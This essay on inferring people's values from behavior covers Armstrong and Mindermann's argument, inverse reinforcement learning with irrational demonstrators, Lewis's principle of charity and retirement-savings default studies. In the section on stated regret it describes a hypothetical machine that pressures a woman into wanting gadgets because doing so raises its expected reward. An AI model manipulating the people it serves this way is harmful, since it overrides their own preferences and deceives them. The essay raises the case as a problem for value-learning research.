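Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a person's mistakes can make his values easier to infer. In one of their traffic examples, a driver prefers either high or low speeds. A rational driver does the same thing in both cases, so watching him doesn't reveal which he prefers. A short-sighted driver merges and stays in his lane if he prefers low speeds, but starts to pass on the right if he prefers high speeds. An observer who knows how short-sighted he is can identify his preference from this one maneuver.

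To find out how common this is, Chan and colleagues simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. They scored an observer by the probability she gave to the true reward after watching. With 30 recorded actions, every kind except a bias in how people perceive gains and losses had at least one setting that made behavior more informative than perfect rationality. Optimism about outcomes helped the observer most. Random errors also helped, just as the smoker's skipped cigarettes reveal how much he likes smoking, while never skipping one would show only that he prefers smoking to not smoking.

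However, these benefits depend on having the right model. When the observer treated a systematically irrational person as noisily rational, she could do worse than if she had ignored his behavior. If she starts with 64 equally likely reward functions, the true one has a probability of about 1.6%, and a bad model can push this below 1% while making her confident in a wrong answer. But Chan and colleagues found evidence that knowing the kind of irrationality, without its exact strength, was still better than assuming noisy rationality.

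They explain why they didn't test this on real people. Researchers could ask volunteers for examples of their behavior along with their true rewards, but would have to infer those rewards from what the volunteers did or reported. If the researchers were wrong about which biases affected the answers, they "would remain deluded about the subjects' true preferences". Chan and colleagues programmed the irrationality in their experiments, so they knew the right model of it. But people who disagree about the smoker's values also disagree about which model of his irrationality is right, so neither side can use the other's model to learn more from his behavior.

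### More demonstrations and more demonstrators

Two papers from 2026 address whether more data might make up for imperfect people. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) have a computer choose the environments in which it observes an expert, so that it learns as much as possible from each demonstration. In tests on random mazes, one version did as well with 20 demonstrations as a method that went through the mazes in turn did with 100. This version often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The simulated expert then moved at random in the more open ones, which showed that it valued all reachable squares equally. A real person in such a maze might pace up and down out of frustration, so this inference also depends on the assumed planner.

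If the expert is noisily rational and the computer knows how noisy, the error in the learned reward falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Villin and colleagues also consider an expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal and acts as if pursuing a nearby reward. Their bound on the error then has a second term, equal to what the expert loses through the mistake, and more demonstrations don't reduce this term.

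This result is about an upper limit and covers only small mistakes of one kind, but the reason for it is more general. With more data, the computer gets closer to the reward that explains the expert's behavior, which in this case isn't the one the expert is supposed to have. Someone who valued the inferred reward would produce the same demonstrations. Calling the expert mistaken therefore requires information from outside the demonstrations, which the paper provides by stipulating the true reward.

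Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, combine data from several imperfect people without modeling how any of them plans. The observer only specifies a limit on how far each person's behavior falls short of optimal under the true reward. The method then keeps every reward function consistent with all of these limits. Each additional person can rule out more reward functions, and under certain conditions the method recovers the right set even though nobody in the data behaves optimally.

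The declared limits largely take the place of a planner in determining which rewards fit the behavior. Suppose the smoker has 1 unit of value to divide between smoking and not smoking, and he always smokes. If the observer declares that the smoker loses nothing by his choices, smoking must be worth at least 0.5 to him. If she allows a loss of 0.2, smoking could be worth as little as 0.4, since not smoking would then be worth 0.6. If smoking is worth only 0.2, as on one version of the weakness reading, he loses 0.6 by smoking, so she would have to allow a loss of at least 0.6 to keep that reading. Kim and colleagues assume that the declared limits never exclude the true reward. The observer can't check this assumption for the smoker without first deciding how badly he is failing by his own standards.

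## Reading the agent's mind or taking its word

All the methods so far start from what a person does. Two people could behave identically in every situation and still think differently. An observer who could look inside their heads, or trust what they told her about themselves, might therefore learn something that their other behavior can't reveal. If that were enough to determine what they value, without any assumption about what counts as an error, the strong claim would be false.

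### Two programs for one poker hand

In an appendix to their paper, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice (a different Alice from the one at the donut store) playing poker against Bob. The shared cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king. Alice holds two more kings, so she has three kings and two tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens, which would give him all four. Alice can't see 45 of the cards, so Bob's two could be any of 990 pairs, and by the odds alone she wins 989 times out of 990. But Bob has been playing as if his cards were very strong.

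Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money, or she may be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win big. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both are consistent with Alice being rational, because she could have judged Bob's cards in different ways. If she went by the odds, she expected to win and called because she wants the money, but if she went by Bob's manner, she expected to lose and called because she wants him to have it.

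Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each version of Alice. The 0.2 in the table is a made-up value.

| | Alice wants money | Alice wants Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates her chance of winning from | The cards | Bob's behavior |
| Calls if the estimate is | Above 0.5 | Below 0.5 |
| In this hand | 0.999, so she calls | 0.2, so she calls |

Alice calls in both cases, but anyone who could read her program would apparently know what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the variables mean what their names suggest. Suppose the variable in the second program had a random name. The program computes 0.2 from Bob's behavior and calls because this is less than 0.5. If 0.2 is Alice's chance of winning, she wants Bob to have the money, but if it is Bob's, she thinks he is bluffing and wants the money herself.

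An observer could try to find out what the number stands for by recording it over many hands. If it is usually low in hands that Alice loses, it looks like an estimate of her own chances. But it could also be an estimate of Bob's chances by someone who is very bad at reading him. To rule this out, the observer has to assume that Alice's beliefs about Bob are mostly right. The observer could also watch hands in which Alice knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work in practice for a human Alice, but only because people already make many normative assumptions when they interpret one another.

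### Labeling the parts of a brain

*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) discussed how a machine might separate preferences from biases, and the researcher Steven Byrnes then asked whether a perfect model of the brain would help. Armstrong took up the question in a second post with the same main title, which distinguishes three levels of knowledge. Black-box knowledge covers only the policy. White-box knowledge adds the algorithm that produces the policy, but without labels. Structured white-box knowledge also includes labels, such as "beliefs" for one part of the algorithm and "preferences" for another, but a brain has no such labels.

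A perfect brain model would provide white-box knowledge, but it still wouldn't label which parts are beliefs and which are preferences. In Armstrong's diagram of an agent, observations feed into a module for beliefs and a module for preferences, and both feed into a third module that selects the action. Swapping the labels on the first two modules leaves the diagram's shape unchanged. An observer can also redraw the boundaries so that these two modules only pass signals along and the action selector contains everything else. This division is almost the same as the indifferent pair, and it is simpler than the sensible division because nobody has to specify where one module ends and the next begins.

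Armstrong's remedy is to add assumptions about the labeled parts, such as that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. If part of Alice's brain changes with every card the dealer turns over, it probably holds beliefs. An opponent of the strong claim should welcome this assumption, since it is purely psychological. However, it only helps separate preferences from beliefs. A habit or a discount rate can be as stable as a taste, so the speed of change won't show which of them is a bias. To identify biases, Armstrong suggests adding disputed judgments such as "this behaviour shows a bias".

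A commenter argued that the right division may be easier to find than this suggests. When hockey teams change ends for the second period, every player starts skating the other way. A description that separates a team's goal from its skills is much shorter, because only the goal has to change. If this separation is so useful to people, a machine would probably find it useful too. Armstrong replied that the division is easy for people because they already have a knack for understanding minds, and that empirical study is needed to learn whether it would also be easy for a machine. Another commenter doubted that preferences are part of the algorithm. Onlookers might instead calculate them from its parts, in which case even a complete search of the brain wouldn't find them.

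### Assuming that stated regret is accurate

Asking people what they value would be easier. What they say is part of their policy, so an observer who already knows the policy gains no new data by asking, but she could add an assumption about which statements to believe. Armstrong proposed starting with stated regret, and assuming that someone who says they wish they had got something else values that thing more than what they got.

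In his example, a woman receives either a sword or a phone at random. She says she is happy if she gets the sword and unhappy if she gets the phone. Without the assumption, she might prefer the phone and simply like saying these things, but with it, she values the sword more. She could still have the perfectly perverse planner, meaning she wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and fails at lying. If she can affect which gift she gets and tries to get the sword, a planner that is perverse about everything no longer fits, though a more complicated one that is perverse about talking and sensible about swords still does. So a preference for simplicity, which was little use on its own, starts to help once the observer has made a normative assumption.

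The assumption needs some care even when everyone is sincere. If Bob turns over the two tens, Alice may well say that she wishes she had folded. She is sorry about the outcome, but calling was a good way to pursue the money, since she had 989 chances in 990 of winning. *Normative assumptions*, in which Armstrong extends the proposal, separates such remarks from ones about the decision itself, like "Why didn't I stop to think?" Only the second kind suggests that the speaker made a mistake. A commenter on the original proposal imagined a disorder that makes someone regret every choice. A woman with this disorder would wish for the phone when she got the sword and for the sword when she got the phone, so the rule would imply that she values each more than the other.

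People also express regret to please someone. The smoker may tell his doctor that he wishes he had quit years ago because that is what patients say. Armstrong accepted that the reliability of stated regret depends on context. He thought that without a complicated account of when to believe it, the observer still faces the original problem of telling biases from values. One could ask the smoker whether he meant it, or train a machine on statements that people have labeled as lies. *Normative assumptions* objects that both methods amount to asking people again. If the smoker might mislead his doctor, he might also mislead whoever asks whether he meant it. If other people do the labeling, their biases determine which of his statements are believed.

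A third problem is that someone can cause the regret. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that serves a person but can also change what the person seems to want, through manipulative advertising or, at the extreme, brain surgery. Suppose a woman is content with her old phone, and her life is worth 10 units to her if the machine leaves her alone. The machine could instead pressure her into wanting gadgets that it can easily supply. The result is worth 100 units if these new wants count as her values, but 9.5 by her old values. Even if the machine assigns only a 1% probability that the new wants count, the expected value of pressuring her is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 9.5 = 10.405 units, which is more than 10, so it pressures her. If its designers also had it treat stated regret as accurate, it would do so with much more confidence, because she would later say she wished she had bought the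 gadgets years ago.

The fact that somebody else brought about a regret isn't reason enough to exclude it. A doctor who shows the smoker a scan of his lungs may bring about his regret, and most people would take what he says next more seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann count advertising as manipulative rather than informative if it leads people to act badly by the standard of their own reward function. To apply this test to the woman's regret, the machine would already have to know her reward function, which is what her regret was supposed to reveal.

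Question order also causes trouble for anyone who trusts what people say about their values. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1983 study of its effect by Howard Schuman and Jacob Ludwig, *The norm of even-handedness in surveys as in life*. The title suggests that people might change an answer to be even-handed. Suppose a woman says her country should limit imports from its neighbor. If an interviewer first asks whether the neighbor may limit imports from her country, she says no, and then feels bound to give the same answer about her own country. The order of the questions may have distorted her second answer, or it may have reminded her of fairness, which she values. Anyone who trusts whatever she says about her values has to accept both of her answers about her own country, although they contradict each other.

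Another commenter on Armstrong's 2020 post, Sammy Martin, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of. Their preferences should be the same in both cases, so a difference would point to a bias. Martin thought this might reduce the number of assumptions an observer needs, though not to zero. The smoker disapproves of smoking, so the comparison would point to a bias, but not show whether it is in his smoking or his disapproval. It would also miss any bias that affects both.

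### Emotions and the stories people tell

*Normative assumptions* describes rationality as mostly logic plus a theory of what doesn't matter. Someone who prefers cereal to curry at breakfast and curry to cereal at lunch isn't contradicting himself, because what people want to eat depends on the time of day. We call a change of preference irrational when we think the two situations were the same in every way that matters.

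Suppose a shopper offers less for a lamp after the seller insults her. Armstrong regards this as something between a bias and a sensible response. He considers the lower offer perfectly rational if the insult and the offer will both be broadcast to the whole world. If she lowers her offer after hearing a low random number, as in the anchoring experiment, he considers it a bias. Her behavior is the same in all three cases. He explains the different verdicts by saying that an insult, unlike a random number, involves a complex emotion such as shame. A few such emotions matter a great deal in the stories people tell about themselves, while small, isolated preferences are quirks that a person could lose without really changing.

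He therefore suggests training a machine to recognize the main human emotions and stories before having it interpret what people say. He admits that the training labels would again be human answers, and that different cultures would tell different stories, but he expects better results than from a machine that invents its own categories. His 2020 post describes a machine that at first treats a psychology paper as just more human behavior to predict. If a handful of labeled examples taught it roughly what a preference is, it could begin to use the paper, along with novels and encyclopedias, as information about people. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. The moral preference for purity, for instance, reuses some of the mental processes behind disgust.

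Someone might also enjoy having a random number influence her. One commenter pointed out that if she enjoyed it enough, the extra money she paid would be the price of an experience she liked. The commenter concluded that anchoring counts as a bias because random numbers aren't the sort of thing people care about, and that we need psychology to work out what they do care about. If psychology could do this alone, the missing assumption would be factual rather than normative.

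### Is what someone wants a fact?

Armstrong and Mindermann think it is more than that. They compare their first result to David Hume's point in his *Treatise* that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from what is without an extra assumption. In their comparison, the person's behavior corresponds to what is, and the reward function to what ought to be.

One objection to the comparison is that a reward function describes what someone wants, which is itself a fact. Alice can want Bob's money even if it isn't true that she ought to have it or that anyone ought to help her win it. On this view, the observer is like a doctor whose patient has symptoms that several diseases could cause. The doctor needs to know how common each disease is, but that is only another fact. The formula from the example with 64 planners allows the same reading. It leaves open how probable each planner is, which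 psychologists could try to find out.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that people must rely on assumptions they didn't learn from observation. People often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes, although the theorem applies to them as much as to machines, so they must share some prior beliefs. But an unlearned belief can still be about facts. If babies are born expecting others to avoid pain, they are correctly predicting what people do, not judging what people ought to do. The argument therefore supports the weak claim but not the strong one.

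Hume's gap certainly separates what Alice wants from what a helper should do for her. Whether such a gap also separates her behavior from what she wants depends on what it is to want something.

### Interpretation as charity

In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagines an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl but nothing about his mind. He asks how the physical facts determine what Karl believes, desires and means. His answer relies on several principles that link the physical facts to the mental ones. Under one of them, the principle of charity, an interpreter should represent Karl as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire". The interpreter has to judge what he ought to believe and desire by her own standards, since Lewis sees no point in her using an opinion she doesn't hold.

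Lewis allows Karl's desires to differ from the interpreter's. She should take into account his different evidence and upbringing, which may have taught him to like raw eel, for example. In a refined version of the principle, she looks for one set of basic values that would lead roughly to her own desires, given her beliefs, and to Karl's desires, given his.

To apply the principle to poker-playing Alice, an interpreter has to make a normative judgment about how a sensible person weighs evidence. An interpreter who thinks Alice ought to go by the odds will presume that she expected to win, and so that she wants the money. One who thinks Bob's confidence is better evidence will presume that she expected to lose, and so that she wants Bob. If Lewis is right, the strong claim already holds at the first step, from behavior to desires.

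Lewis quotes the philosopher Donald Davidson, who wanted interpreters to find a person consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good". Avramides (2025) writes in *Charity Goes Deep* that for Davidson, this charity is not optional. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argues that an interpreter of an unknown language has to work out what a speaker's sentences mean and what the speaker believes at the same time, because the interpreter can't know the beliefs in detail beforehand. This resembles the problem of inferring a planner and a reward function together.

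If so, taking someone's word already involves charity. Another of Lewis's principles is that Karl's beliefs should normally show in what he could be brought to say, unless he has a reason to deceive or be secretive. Lewis suspected there was a matching principle for desires but didn't see how to state it. The rule about stated regret is an attempt at part of such a principle, and the doctor, the gadgets and the order of questions show why it is hard to get right.

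A defender of the weak claim could answer that charity is just part of the definition of "desire". Lewis similarly regarded his principles as common-sense platitudes that define belief and desire. He believed that these principles and the physical facts about Karl together settle what Karl wants, as far as anything does. But an interpreter who follows this definition still has to decide what Karl ought to want, so the definition doesn't remove the normative assumption.

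Charity may also allow more than one interpretation. Lewis adds the principle that Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. For the smoker, this principle supports the preference reading, while charity supports the weakness reading if the interpreter thinks the smoker ought to value his health more. Lewis accepted that when no interpretation satisfies every principle, different compromises may be equally good, and he gave the confused desires of a compulsive thief as a possible example. But he refused to accept that two different interpretations could both be perfect. If someone proved that the known principles allowed this, he would conclude that a principle was missing. Rawling expects many interpretations, perhaps infinitely many, to respect charity and fit the behavior. Hattiangadi and Stefansson argue that the existing theorems of decision theory, which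 derive beliefs and desires from choices, can't make this kind of interpretation possible.

Hattiangadi and Stefansson count Daniel Dennett, together with Davidson and Lewis, as a classic defender of this general approach. Dennett's version depends more openly on a choice. Taking what he calls the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent in order to predict what it will do. In his exchange with Kokotajlo, Armstrong described his own division into planner and reward function as such a stance, except that he adopts it to serve people's preferences rather than to predict their actions. We can judge a predictive stance by its predictions, but all decompositions of the smoker's policy predict the same behavior, so anyone who wants to help him has to choose a stance on other grounds.

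### Desires as states of the brain

A realist would say that Alice's desire for money is a state of her brain, whatever anyone thinks she ought to want, and that scientists could find it. Lewis later moved some way toward this view. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (Lewis 1983), he considers a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C. When one of these is in a certain hardware state, it has the number 6099241494 stored in register 17, because of what that state does in calculators of this model. Suppose one calculator is defective, and the state doesn't have its usual effects in it. Lewis thinks it still has the number in its register when it is in that state. He thinks the same about people. Karl may desire fame because he is in the state that amounts to a desire for fame in most people, even if that state doesn't have its usual role in him.

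On this view, a man can want something and never act on it. Suppose neuroscientists found the brain state that leads most people to look after their health, and then found it in the smoker. They could conclude that he wants to be healthy, although he gives in to his cravings every day, without a view about how he ought to live. If realism of this kind is correct, the first step, from evidence to desires, requires only the weak claim. We could infer what the smoker wants from his brain and facts about other people, though not from his behavior.

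Comparing someone with other people raises its own problem, because, as Lewis admitted, it may be unclear which group the person belongs to. If the neuroscientists compared the smoker only with other smokers, they might find that the same state mostly produces promises to doctors. Comparison also can't reveal a fault that everyone has. If all people discount hyperbolically, a man who does so is working normally for a human, and the calculator test gives no reason to call it a bias. Lewis also kept the principle of charity. On his later view, the correct interpretation of a brain state is the one that best satisfies his principles across the whole group, so charity now applies to people in general instead of to Karl alone. A realist who wants to do without charity needs another way to say what makes a state a desire.

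### Deciding which states to serve

Suppose the realist succeeds, and scientists produce a complete list of the smoker's inner states. The list includes a craving that comes with his morning coffee, a lasting concern for his health, a wish for his doctor to think well of him, and a habit of reaching for his pocket. Each of these is real and affects what he does.

Kokotajlo expected something like this. In an appendix to his reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, he predicted that better theories of the mind would explain behavior in terms of many components that don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. People would then have to debate which components a machine should be faithful to and which it should try to improve on. They would call the first the reward and the second the planner. He thought these debates might be impossible to resolve, because they could depend on subjective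 or philosophical considerations. This was a considerable concession, since he was defending simplicity in that reply.

The realist can reply that the debate Kokotajlo describes is about how to treat the man, and that the list already establishes what he wants. This is a fair reply to anyone who holds that wants are never plain facts. But the list includes both the craving and the concern for his health, and it doesn't mark either as an error. Someone who discounts the craving as a bias decides that it should count for less, and that decision requires a normative assumption. So even a complete science of desire would refute the strong claim only about what people want, not about which of their wants are mistakes.

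Armstrong's later research agenda contains a decision of this sort. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* describes the agenda as starting with simple comparisons that people make in their own mental models, such as judging one outcome better than another. The agenda sorts these comparisons into levels, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down. The smoker's wish to be free of his craving would therefore help determine how much the craving counts. Szasz, who trusted actions over words, would have given the craving priority, and a complete list of the smoker's inner states wouldn't show that Szasz was wrong.

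## Retirement savings and the default option

Economists usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which they infer from behavior. In an example given by Rawat and Rust, Gillingham and colleagues inferred what Danes want from the cars they owned and traded under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. They calculated that lowering this tax and raising the tax on gas could leave most citizens better off. This assumes that people buy the cars they prefer. With retirement savings, assuming that people choose what they prefer leads to a contradiction, because similar people make opposite choices depending on what happens if they do nothing.

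### One firm, two defaults

In the best-known case, Madrian and Shea studied a large American health care and insurance firm in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001). The firm offered a 401(k), a workplace plan in which employees save part of their pay for retirement. Until April 1998, new employees had to sign up to join. After that, the firm enrolled them at 3% of salary unless they opted out. Under both rules, it added 50 cents for every dollar an employee saved, up to 6% of salary, and employees had to stay two years to keep this match.

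Madrian and Shea compared employees hired before and after the change. The two groups had similar observable characteristics, but participation was 48 percentage points higher with automatic enrollment. Many of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the savings rate and investment fund the firm had picked for them, although few earlier employees had chosen that combination.

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, reanalyzed the same firm's data. In their sample, 49.1% of employees joined when they had to opt in, and 85.9% stayed in when they had to opt out. Madrian and Shea's gap is larger because they compared employees with the same length of service. Nobody observed the same new employee under both rules. But if the groups were alike and nobody would reject the default under both rules, then about 49 in 100 employees would join under either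 rule, 14 would stay out under either, and 37 would accept whichever default they got.

If each of the 37 has a preference about being in the plan that doesn't depend on the default, then each gets the wrong outcome under one of the defaults. In the terms used for the smoker, the default then affects their planner and not their reward function. Their behavior doesn't show which outcome is wrong.

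### Saving over a career

The effect of the default shrinks over time. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, examined more than 100 American plans and a British panel. He found the familiar large effects after 12 months but only modest average increases in savings after 36 months. Employees who started outside the plan later saved more, making up much of the difference.

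Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller than We Thought?*, followed employees at nine firms that introduced automatic enrollment, automatic yearly increases in the savings rate, or both between 2005 and 2011. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant savings rate that would have produced the same retirement savings by the time the person left. The calculated rate rose by 0.6% of income at the four firms that introduced automatic enrollment alone, by 0.2% at the two that already had automatic enrollment and added yearly increases, and by 0.8% at the three that introduced both at once.

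Projecting from employees' first year alone would have given an average effect of 2.6% of income, compared with the 0.6% that Choi and colleagues found across all nine firms. Besides the catching up, the effect was smaller because many employees left before they could keep the match, and people took out 42% of their balances in cash when they left. Employees also often rejected the automatic increases, and only 43% accepted the first one in a larger sample of 21 plans. Nine firms is a small sample, and the long-run figures assume that people who leave behave the same way at their next employer. But statistics from much larger groups of savers also show many withdrawals and lost matches.

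Economists can also interpret the withdrawals in two ways, as a mistake or as evidence of what employees want. Choi and colleagues cite a model in which employees give too much weight to the present, which makes them passive and also leads them to spend their savings when they change jobs. In that model, the withdrawal is a second mistake. But these employees may never have wanted to lock their money away and may have taken it back at the first opportunity, in which case the firm made a mistake by enrolling them.

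### Four explanations for staying with the default

Economists have offered several explanations for why the 37 keep the default. They may pay no attention to the plan, or they may intend to choose but keep putting it off. Switching may be more trouble than it is worth to them, or they may take the default as advice from their employer. The best default can depend on which explanation is correct.

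In an example with made-up numbers, ten employees would accept any default, and each stays at the firm for a year. Four would be better off in the plan and six with the money in their pay. The trouble of making a choice has a cost in dollars. The table gives the total loss to the ten employees under three possible rules.

| Why they stay put | Cost of choosing | Default: out | Default: in at 3% | Everyone must choose |
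|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cost of switching | $250 each | **$400** | $600 | $2,500 |
| Inattention | $250 each | $4,000 | **$600** | $2,500 |
| Procrastination | $20 each | $4,000 | $600 | **$200** |

If they stay put because of a real cost, each of them must have less than $250 at stake, or they would switch. Suppose the wrong outcome costs each of them $100. Leaving everyone out then harms the four savers by $400 in total, which is the smallest loss. Nobody has made a mistake in this case. (A full calculation would include other employees, who do switch and pay $250 for it.)

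Inattentive employees may have much more at stake, since they have never considered whether switching is worth it. In the second row, staying out costs each of the four savers $1,000 and being in the plan still costs each of the other six $100, so enrolling everyone is now best.

In the third row, the stakes are the same, but choosing takes only $20 worth of trouble. Employees put it off because they count everything after today at half its value. For a saver who loses about $3 for each day outside the plan, choosing today means $20 of trouble, and choosing tomorrow means the same trouble plus the $3 loss. Tomorrow's $23 counts as only $11.50 today, so the saver waits. The next day the comparison is the same. Requiring everyone to choose takes $200 worth of trouble in total and gives all ten employees what they want.

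If employees instead treat the default as advice, the firm should set it to the rate it would recommend. For someone who earns $40,000 and stays long enough to keep the match, the employer contributes $1,200 a year if they save 6% and $600 if they save 3%. A firm that expects its employees to follow its advice and stay might therefore enroll them at 6%. Following advice from someone better informed is not obviously a mistake either.

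Researchers can test some of these explanations. Madrian and Shea thought that inertia played a part, and that employees also took the default as investment advice. Goldin and Reck doubt that advice mattered much, because employees who had joined under the old rule did not move their savings to the new default rate. They add that employees have reason to distrust advice from an employer who matches contributions, since the employer pays less when they save less. The first argument isn't conclusive, because longer-serving employees might have thought the advice was meant only for new ones.

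In *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?*, Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018) randomly assigned employees in Afghanistan to different versions of a salary-linked savings account. Enrolling people by default raised participation by 40 percentage points, about as much as matching 50% of their contributions. After further tests, they attributed the effect mainly to a bias toward the present and to the mental effort of thinking through different savings plans.

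Suppose employees stay with the default option to avoid the mental effort of choosing. One economist might count that effort as a real burden and conclude that they are choosing well. Another might call avoiding it a mistake, because a better old age is worth an hour's thought. The strong claim that separating biases from values requires normative assumptions depends on cases like this, where the economists disagree only about whether anyone has made an error.

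Choukhmane's estimate of the switching cost gives more support to an opponent of that claim. Earlier studies had put the cost at thousands of dollars, which seemed too high for filling in a form, so a mistake seemed the more likely explanation. Choukhmane's estimate was about $250. He argues that the earlier figures were higher because they ignored that employees who save nothing now can save more later, and so lose little by waiting. Choi and colleagues explain that, in his model, new employees also have little reason to hurry when they may leave before they can keep the match. Accounting for these incentives made it more plausible that employees who keep the default are acting sensibly.

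But Choukhmane inferred the $250 from behavior, using a model of how people plan over a lifetime. Someone who faces $20 of trouble and procrastinates can behave like someone who faces a much higher cost, as in the third row of the table. The estimate also doesn't settle whether automatic enrollment is good for people. Choukhmane concludes that it is good if the policymaker is paternalistic or strongly favors redistribution. Both conditions concern the policymaker's values rather than the employees' behavior.

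### Which choices should count

Economists who want to judge a default without first settling on an explanation need some other way to decide which choices reveal preferences. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin asked what an observer must assume to identify a choice as a mistake. Suppose a fair coin has landed heads five times in a row. A gambler can choose either $10 if the next toss is heads or $9 if it is tails, and he bets on tails. If he cares only about money, he must wrongly believe that tails is more likely, but if he enjoys betting on tails, he may know the odds. The observer can conclude that he made a mistake only if she assumes that he doesn't care which side he bets on.

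For pensions, the corresponding assumption is that an employee's preference for being in the plan doesn't depend on the default. Goldin and Reck call this frame separability, where a frame is a feature of the situation that affects what people choose but not which option they prefer. In their example of someone who chooses hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer, the season isn't a frame, because it changes what the person wants. Classifying the default as a frame is a modest assumption, since hardly anyone wants a pension because of how the enrollment form works. But it implies only that the 37 choose wrongly under one of the two defaults, not which one.

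Bernheim and Rangel proposed in 2009 that economists respect the choices a person makes consistently across frames. If an employee would join under both defaults, the plan counts as better for him. When his choices conflict, the economist may judge some choice situations unreliable and use only the rest. Suppose she discards the choices made under automatic enrollment, because employees may not have noticed that the firm had enrolled them. The 37% of employees whose choices conflict then count as preferring to stay out, and only 49% of all employees count as wanting the plan. If she instead discards the choices made under the old rule, because people put off signing up, the 37% count as wanting the plan, and the total rises to 86%.

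Goldin and Reck see little reason to believe that everyone chooses well under either default. They also point out that economists usually observe each employee under only one default, and so can't tell which employees would choose the same way under both. A complete model of how people choose would avoid this difficulty, but Goldin and Reck warn that competing models often lead to different conclusions about welfare and are hard to tell apart by observation. The observer of the smoker had the same problem with planners.

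### Employees who ignore the default

Goldin and Reck's own method starts with employees who go against the default. Someone who signs up under the old rule has rejected the default of staying out. If nobody does the opposite of the default, this person would also have stayed in under automatic enrollment. Likewise, someone who opts out of automatic enrollment would not have signed up under the old rule. Since the two groups of employees were alike, these people represent everyone whom the default doesn't influence. They make up 49.1 + 14.1 = 63.2% of employees, and the share of them who prefer the plan is

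49.1 / (49.1 + 14.1) = 77.7%.

Goldin and Reck decide which choices count by assuming what they call the consistency principle, that anyone who would choose the same option under both defaults prefers that option. They acknowledge that this fails if a bias affects choices under both defaults. Suppose an employee stays out of the pension plan under either default because he gives too much weight to this month's spending. The method treats his choice as a preference not to have a pension, although a critic of impatience would say it is the most serious mistake of all.

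Some of the results fit that reading. Goldin and Reck find that employees likely to leave within two years, who would lose the match, more often prefer to stay out. But a short stay can't explain every refusal, and the method can't identify which of the others result from impatience.

An estimate for the whole workforce still has to include the 37, and Goldin and Reck show how that estimate depends on what one assumes about them.

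| Assumption about employees whom the default influences | Share of all employees who prefer the plan |
|---|---|
| Some may do the opposite of the default | 35.0% to 100% |
| All of them follow the default | 49.1% to 85.9% |
| They follow it, and want the plan no more often than other employees | 49.1% to 77.7% |
| They follow it because they have little at stake | 69.2% |
| They follow it, and want the same as others of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75.0% |
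| They follow it, and want the same as other employees overall | 77.7% |

The lowest figure comes from a strange but possible workforce. Suppose that 14.1% of employees sign up when they have to opt in but drop out when the firm enrolls them, 50.9% follow the default, and 35.0% join under both rules. These groups produce exactly the participation rates Goldin and Reck observed. If everyone in the first two groups would prefer to stay out, 65.0% of the workforce doesn't want the plan.

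Goldin and Reck have some evidence about the more realistic assumptions. In groups of employees where the default influences fewer people, more people tend to prefer the plan. This suggests that the 37 want it less often than the others do, so 77.7% is probably too high. Goldin and Reck conclude that a majority of employees want to participate under plausible assumptions. That seems reasonable if one accepts the consistency principle. Most of the assumptions in the table are psychological rather than normative.

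An experiment could provide more direct evidence about employees like the 37. Goldin and Reck suggest making people less sensitive to the default without changing what they prefer, for example by removing time pressure. They illustrate this with invented data about whether customers let a company use their personal information. At first, 40% allow it when they have to opt in and 65% when they have to opt out, so 75% make the same choice under either default. Under better conditions, the figures are 45% and 50%, so 95% make the same choice. The share who allow it under either default has risen by only 5 points, so just a quarter of the 20% who became consistent prefer to allow it, compared with 53% of those who were consistent from the start.

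This would reveal a lot about people influenced by defaults, but it assumes that the choices they make without time pressure reflect their values. Most people would accept that assumption. It becomes harder to accept if the experiment changes how much people think about old age, because one could then describe the result as either a better decision or a new preference.

### Is there a preference underneath?

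All of these calculations assume that the 37 have a preference. In Goldin and Reck's model, every employee, even one who would accept whatever the firm chose, has a most-preferred option. They define a preference as the degree to which an option furthers a person's objectives, "whatever those may be". The model treats the default as interfering with this preference, and the economist's task is to remove the default's influence.

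Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticize this approach, which they call preference purification. They object that it presupposes a rational agent inside each person, whose preferences would show if errors didn't distort them, and that there is no psychological evidence of such an agent. An employee who has never thought about pensions may have no view about this one that the default could distort. He may want a comfortable old age, a holiday this summer and less paperwork, with no fixed ranking of the three. If so, neither default leads him into a mistake, and there is no fact about whether he belongs with the 49 or with the 14.

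Goldin and Reck discuss the view, which they trace to the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, that inconsistent people lack preferences worth respecting. They note that someone who holds this view could stop at the 77.7% figure and never ask what those people want. But a firm still has to choose a default, and the default affects only the people this view leaves out.

A defender of purification has a good answer to the charge that it relies on bad psychology. He can say, as the opponent of the strong claim did about the smoker, that an employee's real preference is just what he would choose if he were well informed and had time to think. Economists can investigate this without finding a rational agent in his head, just as a doctor can say how far a patient could walk if his leg weren't broken.

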